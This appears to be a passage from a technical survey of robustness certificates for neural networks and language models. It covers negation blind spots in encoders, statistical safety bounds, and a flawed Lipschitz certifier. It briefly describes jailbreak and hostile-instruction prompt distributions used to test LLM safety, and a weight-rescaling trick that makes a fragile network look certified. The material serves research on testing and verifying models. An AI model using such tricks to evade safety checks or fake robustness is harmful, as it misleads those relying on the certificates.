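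The same test on 64 paragraphs, typically of about 110 tokens, gave a very different result. Every paragraph passed with the OpenAI encoder, even for heavy paraphrases and changed attributes. This is surprising, because one changed attribute is a smaller part of a long text. For half of the paragraphs, the distances imply that every changed attribute lowered the cosine with the original to below 0.77. A single altered date would not normally do that, so the edits may have changed much more of the text than one attribute. Someone should check the edits before relying on this result for long documents.

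Distances also predicted the search results poorly. Rewording the short questions changed which documents were in the top ten in 81% of cases with the OpenAI encoder and 85% with the open one. Koomullil found that r was too large to predict which rewordings would change the results. The similarity bound is sound, but in these tests it was usually too loose to certify the search results.

### Certifying changes of meaning in images

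A photograph can also change in meaning, for example when the object in it changes shape or colour. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes in words and certifies how strong a change can get while CLIP's classification stays the same. For a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, the method works as follows.

1. Embed the texts "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two embeddings define a plane.
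2. Split the photograph's embedding into a part that lies in this plane and a part at right angles to it.
3. Rotate the part in the plane towards the direction of the second text and leave the other part unchanged. The embedding keeps a length of 1.
4. For any two classes, the margin after a rotation to the angle φ is A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where A, B and C come from the embeddings of the photograph and the texts.
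5. Find the angles at which a margin is zero. The label can change only at these angles.

Suppose the full change is a rotation in which the angle φ goes from 0 to 40 degrees, and the label's margin over its only rival is 0.05 cos φ − 0.10 sin φ + 0.01. The margin falls from 0.06 to zero at 31.7 degrees, so the label stays the same for the first 79% of the change. In Yang and colleagues' example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% and then becomes "samosa".

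The calculation is exact, but it covers a curve in embedding space rather than a set of photographs. To connect the two, Yang and colleagues assume that cosine similarity to a text measures how strongly an image has the property the text describes. If this assumption is wrong, the certificate still holds for points on the curve, but the embeddings of photographs of increasingly triangular dumplings may not lie on it.

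Yang and colleagues allow for error by assuming the real embeddings stay within a distance δ of the curve. The margin then has to be greater than δ times the distance between the two classes' text embeddings, which is the same condition as in the captions example. If the class texts have a similarity of 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the margin in the example has to stay above 0.032. It does for only the first 15.4 degrees, so the certified part of the change shrinks from 79% to 39%.

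The experiments tried different values of δ without measuring the true one. Yang and colleagues define δ as a limit on the distance between the embeddings of matching images and texts. In CLIP, the photograph in the captions example had a similarity of 0.28 to its best caption, so their embeddings are 1.2 apart. A δ of 1.2 is too large for any certificate, because an embedding of length 1 is never more than 1 away from a decision boundary that passes through the origin. Any useful certificate therefore depends on real images being much closer to the curve than to their captions.

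Yang and colleagues tested how well the curves match real changes. They generated series of images in which one property gradually changes, fitted a reference curve to the images' embeddings, and compared the share of each curve on which the label stays the same. For texture changes in pet photographs, the two shares differed by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 18.1 points for ExactLine, an older method that follows a straight line between two images. For shape changes in flower photographs, the difference was 8.7 points, compared with 19.3 for ExactLine.

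Results on real photographs varied more. The average difference was zero for several properties but 26.8 points for aircraft viewpoint. For picture style in Caltech101, a general image collection, it was 11.9 points, slightly worse than ExactLine's 10.5. Defining the endpoint of the change with a reference image instead of text usually helped. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a difference of zero is weak evidence when the label never changes on the reference curve. They also used the vision-language model itself to order the real photographs, so this test partly relies on the assumption it is meant to check.

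Negation is one case where the assumption fails. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in encoders of this type, adding "not" to a concept moved the text embedding by 31% of its length. For embeddings of length 1, this gives a cosine of 0.95 between a phrase and its negation. Images without the concept tended to score higher along the direction of this shift than images with it, but the averages were only 0.008 and −0.017. The embedding therefore contains information about the negation, but plain cosine similarity barely reflects it.

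### Opposite answers with similar embeddings

The same weakness affects comparisons between a language model's answers. If a perturbed prompt changes the answer from "the drug is safe with alcohol" to "the drug is not safe with alcohol", an encoder may give the two answers similar embeddings because they share almost every word. The text distance used in the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 experiments would also be small, because adding "not" is a very small edit.

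*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 under SONAR, a sentence encoder from Meta. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless edit also accepts the negation.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compared a model's conclusion with a reference answer. The conclusion was the closest text to the reference, but the negated reference came second. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline with its paraphrase and its negation. Most of the general-purpose encoders it tried did not rate the paraphrase as much more similar to the headline than the negation.

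These are single examples, but *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found a similar pattern on average in two models that match text with sound recordings. The embedding of a query that excludes a sound was slightly closer to that of the query that asks for the sound than to that of its own paraphrase. In one of the models, negating a concept changed the embedding only 12% as much as replacing the concept with another.

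The problem varies between encoders, and training can reduce it. Most of Koomullil's short questions passed the test when the rewordings were only small surface changes and the change of meaning was a negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses sets of sentences written by a language model to train encoders to be more sensitive to negation and to hedging words such as "might". But better average sensitivity doesn't guarantee that an encoder will distinguish a particular pair of answers, so a test that compares embeddings of answers, such as the one by Rauba and colleagues, could still miss a change from "yes" to "no".

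### Statistical certificates for generated text

Another approach is to check each answer for a property, such as whether it contains private information, and bound the probability that an answer has that property. This does not rely on embedding distance to reflect differences in meaning. The guarantee instead depends on the checker and on the prompts and answers that it covers.

The narrowest guarantees cover random answers to one fixed prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which extend the 3/n rule to any number of failures. If 2 out of 1,000 answers are harmful, the 95% upper limit on the probability is 0.63%, compared with 0.3% when none are. Harmful answers may be too rare to appear in ordinary samples, so Nazeri and colleagues use the model's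 internal activations to find the beginnings of answers that are more likely to become harmful. This can prove that the probability of harm is at least some small value even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful answers.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out that a lower limit on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their program computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that an answer passes a given check, without sampling. It builds a tree of possible answers, one token at a time, and always extends the most probable unfinished branch. Suppose the finished answers that pass the check have a total probability of 0.60, those that fail have 0.25, and the unfinished branches have the remaining 0.15. The probability of passing must then be between 0.60 and 0.75. If the developer requires at least 0.90, the program can certify that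 the prompt is risky. To certify that a prompt is safe, the program would have to find passing answers with a total probability of at least 0.90, which is harder when the model has many ways to word a long answer.

Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test five open models for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. It certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. Its bounds assume that the model samples tokens from its unmodified probabilities, so different sampling settings require a new calculation.

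They also combined the bounds for single prompts into a bound for a distribution of prompts, each of which places hostile instructions around the same request. For every model and task, at least 42% of these prompts were risky, with 95% confidence. As with random trials, the bound applies only to prompts drawn from that distribution.

*Lumos* (2025) also covers random variations of a prompt. For each of ten requests, it drew 50 jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get past a model's safety training. It certified that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 responds safely with probability between 0.60 and 1 for one request, and between 0 and 0.56 for another. These limits, too, apply only to jailbreaks drawn in the same way.

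The checker may be a language model that makes mistakes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on such a judge's average error over a fixed distribution of prompts and answers. The developer must recalculate the limit if that distribution changes, as it can with a change to the model that writes the answers, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts. Even if the distribution stays the same, a judge with an average error of 2% could be wrong about every prompt of one rare kind.

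BEAVER accepts any fixed rule that is applied to the complete answer, and Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to that rule. An engineer could choose the rule that an answer passes if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's embedding is above 0.95. BEAVER might then correctly prove that 99% of answers pass. But with an encoder such as SONAR, an answer that means the opposite of the reference could pass too.

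## What can a certificate get wrong or leave unproved?

A certificate can be wrong because of an error in the program that issued it. It can also be valid but prove a different property from the one the engineer cares about. For example, it may prove that a network's answer stays the same under perturbation without proving that the answer is correct.

### Three flaws in a Lipschitz certifier

A Lipschitz certificate compares a network's margin with its Lipschitz constant, so it is unreliable if the program miscalculates the constant. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021. These flaws make it certify answers that a small perturbation can change.

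The first mistake is in how the program estimates a layer's constant. The program repeatedly multiplies a test vector by the layer's weights and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero when it rescales, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length. If small weights shrink the vector to length 10⁻¹⁰, the rescaled vector has length 0.09 instead of 1, and the estimated constant is too low.

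To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) that was 98.45% accurate and had not been trained for robustness. They halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, then repeated this several times. The two changes cancel out, so the network was as fragile as before. But the program uses a different calculation for the last layer, so only the second-to-last layer's constant came out too low. The program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found harmful perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Anyone who publishes a network online could use the same trick to make it look robust.

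The second flaw is that the program skips any class whose score equals the winner's, when it should compare the winner with every other class. If all the scores are equal, it makes no comparisons and certifies the answer at every radius, although the true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces equal scores, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three networks they tried.

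The third problem comes from floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the program calculated a constant of 0 and certified every answer at every radius. This is probably because it squares the weights, and the usual 32-bit format rounds the result, about 10⁻⁷⁶, to 0.

### Estimating a constant from below

Fixing these mistakes would not make the method sound, because the estimate approaches the true constant from below. The method, power iteration, starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, where M is the layer's matrix, and then measures how much M stretches the result. The true constant is the largest stretch over all vectors, so the stretch of any one vector can't exceed it and is usually smaller. If the starting vector is at right angles to the direction that M stretches most, the estimate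 may never reach the true constant.

Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, a newer method that approaches the constant from above. It works on the matrix itself.

1. Replace M with MᵀM, which has a constant equal to the square of M's. Do this n times.
2. Square every entry of the result, add up the squares and take the square root. This is the Frobenius norm, and no matrix stretches a vector by more than its Frobenius norm.
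3. Take the square root n more times, to undo the squaring in step 1.

For example, suppose M multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 2.9, so its constant is 3. The table shows both estimates, with power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.950 | 4.173 |
| 1 | 2.954 | 3.510 |
| 3 | 2.960 | 3.087 |
| 5 | 2.967 | 3.005 |
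| 10 | 2.980 | 3.000 |

After ten steps, power iteration's estimate of a layer's Lipschitz constant is less than 1% too low. But in a network with ten such layers, the product of the estimates is 6.5% too low, which makes every certified radius 7% too large. Stopping Gram iteration early makes the radius too small, so the certificate still holds.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The specification is the definition of robustness, so the proof rules out all three flaws. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It shortens them to 16 decimal places to save time, and increases its bound by the largest error this could cause. The proof assumes a few standard theorems of linear algebra.

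The program calculates the constants once for each network, and certifying an answer then takes about 8 milliseconds. The table shows the results on a laptop. Fashion MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Images | Accuracy | Radius | Time to calculate the constants | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
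| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

The verified program's share of certified answers was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than the unverified program's. On MNIST, several attacks failed to change the answer for 97.46% of the images, so the true share of robust answers is between 95.74% and 97.46%.

The CIFAR-10 figures are low mainly because the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues cite a certified robust accuracy of 78.1% at the same radius for more advanced networks, but with unverified certifiers. An engineer who wants a verified certifier therefore has to accept a weaker network.

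Even with the verified program, a certificate may not hold for the network as it runs in practice. The proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, but the running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Its scores can differ slightly from those in the proof, and if two scores are nearly equal, rounding could change which class scores highest. Tobler and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

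### Counterexamples at the edge of the set

Rounding also makes it hard to check a claim that a property is false. VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers try to prove properties of neural networks or find counterexamples. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that shows it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so the organisers need a clear rule for which counterexamples count.

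Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that a tolerance on the input changes the property being checked. Suppose a network with one input answers "cat" up to 0.50005 and "dog" above that, and the property is that it answers "cat" for every input from 0 to 0.5. The property is true, and a verifier could prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another verifier could submit 0.50008 as a counterexample, and the organisers would have to accept both the proof and the counterexample.

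The competition's 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the set of allowed inputs. The organisers run the network on that input, using a fixed version of standard software, and check the output. If the output violates the property with no error allowed, the counterexample is correct, and any verifier that claimed a proof loses points. If it violates the property only when an error of up to 0.0001 in the output is allowed, the counterexample still earns full points, but a verifier that claimed a proof doesn't lose points.

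The organisers kept the tolerance on the output because different programs can get different scores for the same network and input. A verifier and the organisers' software may add the same numbers in different orders, and in 32-bit arithmetic the order can change the result. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

In borderline cases, two verifiers can therefore give opposite answers about the same property and both earn full points. The organisers' software also rounds, so a different version or processor could move a counterexample from one category to the other. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise that makes results reproducible but can't settle these cases independently of the software. An engineer who relies on a certificate can avoid most of the problem by requiring the smallest margin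 in the set to exceed the largest possible rounding error, not just zero.

### Stable answers that are wrong

A sound certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so the answer can still be wrong. On CIFAR-10, the verified certifier certified the network's answers for 46.12% of the test images. Those answers were correct for 35.95% of the test images and wrong for the other 10.17%.

| Images | Wrong answers among all images | Wrong answers among certified images |
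|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.3% | 22% |

Certified answers are wrong less often than uncertified ones, so a certificate is some evidence that an answer is right. But on CIFAR-10, more than one in five certified answers were wrong. Certified robust accuracy excludes these errors only because test images come with labels. A new image has no label, and the certificate can't show whether the network's answer is wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer while the network is running, and they consider no current approach close to this.

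A certificate can prove that a network is correct when its task has an exact definition. *Spec2Weights* (2026) covers small networks whose weights a language model writes to match a specification, such as finding the length of the shortest route between two points on a road map. The shortest-route network passed every test on maps with up to 200 points, but the certificate showed that it gives wrong answers for distances of 4,097 or more. The method can't certify a network for a task with no exact specification, such as recognising cats.

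### Real changes outside the ball

A perturbation set can leave out most of the variation in the inputs a network will receive. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between MNIST images of the same digit as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one test image of a "1", the closest training image was 0.53 away, but changing that training image by 0.2 made a network classify it as an "8". No certified ball around the training image can therefore contain the test image.

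For every digit, even the two closest images were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in VNN-COMP 2021. Geng and colleagues conclude that certifying a ball around every training image would cover none of the test images.

An engineer can avoid this by computing a certificate for each new image, as the Lipschitz and smoothing methods allow. But that certificate covers only tiny changes to the image, so it doesn't show that the network would give the same answer for a photograph of the same object from a slightly different angle.

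### Changes that should alter the answer

A large enough ball contains images that should get a different answer. Tramèr and colleagues call a network's failure to change its answer for such images excessive invariance. In their example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of Euclidean length 19, but adding random noise of the same length still leaves a picture of a goldfinch.

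Suppose the smallest change that turns a picture into something else has length 19. If the network is robust only up to 19, some longer, harmless changes may still fool it. If it is robust beyond 19, it will give the old answer for a picture that shows something new. No radius avoids both errors unless the distance always ranks pictures of the same thing as closer than pictures of different things. Finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because a program could use it to classify any picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture.

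Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much a network can ignore when changes to its input have no size limit. They built an ImageNet classifier that loses no information, so one can recover the image from its outputs. It has as many outputs as inputs, but uses only 1,000 of them, the class scores, to choose a class. Its accuracy was 70.5%, about the same as VGG-19, a standard network.

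1. Run the network on one image and keep its 1,000 class scores.
2. Run it on a second image and keep all the other outputs.
3. Combine the two sets of outputs and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new images looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first, so the distance between their scores and the first image's is zero even though they show different things. Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results with an ordinary network, ResNet-152, by searching for images with nearly the same scores, much as Sabour and colleagues had done with hidden activations.

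"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes networks' failure to respond to changes in an image's class partly to the usual training objective. This objective rewards a network for finding any clues that predict the label, so once the network has found enough, it gains little from using the others. The paper adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the outputs the network normally ignores. Training the network to make this classifier fail pushes information about the class into the class scores. The paper proves that the scores then keep all the information about the class, assuming that the ignored outputs end up with none and that changes to the images don't add any.

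Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to perturbations that change the true label. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, where more robust networks disagreed with people more often about the altered digits. Even networks trained for a radius below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

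To alter a digit, their program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the limit allowed. At a limit of 0.4, it could dim a white stroke to 0.6 or draw a grey stroke of 0.4 on the black background. They also altered some images by hand. A change succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new digit.

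| Largest change to any pixel | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at 0.4 agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by the program and, as the first section reported, on 12% of those altered by hand. People changed their answers for 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them on roughly 63% and 12%. The certificate therefore accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, because it guarantees that the network will keep its original answer, which is wrong for most of the images altered by hand.

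This problem depends on the radius. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which anyone had trained networks with large robust radii. The ImageNet certificates described earlier have radii of at most 1, far below the distance of 19 needed to replace the goldfinch with a pineapple (assuming the same pixel scale). Existing certificates for photographs therefore mostly cover too few changes. Tramèr and colleagues expect photograph classifiers to show excessive invariance too once researchers can certify much larger balls. They suggest that training on altered images with correct labels may reduce both kinds of error.

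### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues tried to replace the ball with a set defined by the network's activations. They reasoned that two images of the same digit may be far apart in pixels but still switch on many of the same neurons. A ReLU neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is 0. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free.

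The pattern for a digit comes from running the network on all the training images of that digit and counting how often each neuron is on. With δ = 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least 99% of the images, and off if it was on for at most 1%. In a toy example with six neurons, ten points of one class produced two combinations. Eight points gave on, off, off, on, off, on, and the other two differed only in having the second neuron on. With δ = 1, the pattern leaves the second neuron free and fixes the other five.

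A verifier can then try to prove three things.

- Every input that follows the pattern gets the digit's label, however far it is from any training image.
- Every input that follows the pattern and also lies within a given ball gets that label.
- No input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

Fixing ReLU neurons as on or off also makes the proofs easier. Once every neuron is fixed, the constraints become linear, and the inputs that satisfy them form a region with flat sides, as *E-Globe* (2026) explains in its proof. Each neuron left unfixed can double the number of cases to check. In a network with 1,000 neurons, fixing 900 cuts the maximum number of cases from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, and a verifier can rule out many of these at once.

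For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved the first property over the whole input space. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a "1", or 84%, while balls around the training images cover none. The 84% that the paper reports for MNIST comes from this one digit. Across all ten digits, their counts show that total coverage depends on δ.

| δ | Test images (of 10,000) that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
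|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ fixes more neurons, which makes the pattern stricter. At δ = 1, for any two digits, some inputs can follow both patterns. At δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that no input can follow both, but more than a fifth of the test images no longer follow their own digit's pattern.

Combining a pattern with a ball allowed proofs at much larger radii. With δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved the combined property for all seven MNIST images they tested at a radius of 0.05, and for six at 0.3, although the network was known not to be robust for any of the seven. On CIFAR-10 they tested another seven images, checking only that the network would not confuse each image's class with the next class on the list. With δ = 0.90, they proved this for six images at a radius of 0.012, five at 0.024 and three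 at 0.12. One image failed in every test. Patterns this strict covered only 8% of the test images on MNIST.

These larger radii don't mean the network became more robust, because the harmful perturbations are still in the ball. The claim no longer covers them because they don't follow the pattern. A system could check whether each input follows the pattern and reject those that don't, which takes only one run of the network. But that run also produces the label, so the proof adds little about the input itself. Checking one input also doesn't show that nearby inputs follow the pattern, and a small perturbation could switch one neuron and remove the guarantee.

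In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to cover more inputs by leaving out of the specification any neurons the proof doesn't need. Their basic method removes one neuron at a time and leaves it out if the verifier Marabou can still prove the property. They illustrate the result with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in one type of head-on encounter. The table shows each specification's coverage of the region where the network advises a weak left turn.

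| Specification | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| One pattern from each of the three points and its surroundings | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with unnecessary neurons removed | 32.43% |

The best pattern covers almost eight times as much as the balls but leaves out two thirds of the region. For larger networks, running the verifier for every neuron takes too long, so Geng and colleagues use adversarial examples to estimate which neurons matter. They did this for VGG-19, but proving that the resulting pattern guarantees a label was still impractical.

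Patterns also depend on data, as do the networks they describe. The training images determine which neurons a pattern fixes, and their labels determine which images count as a "1". In 2023, Geng and colleagues called their verified pattern a reasonable machine-checkable definition of that digit. But they also show a test image labelled "7" that a verified pattern for "1" covers, although their counts list no such image at δ = 0.99. They argue that the image also looks like a "1" to people, which may be true, but someone has to look at it to decide. If a network has learned to ignore a difference that matters, images that differ in that way can follow the same pattern, and the verifier will prove that they all get the same label.
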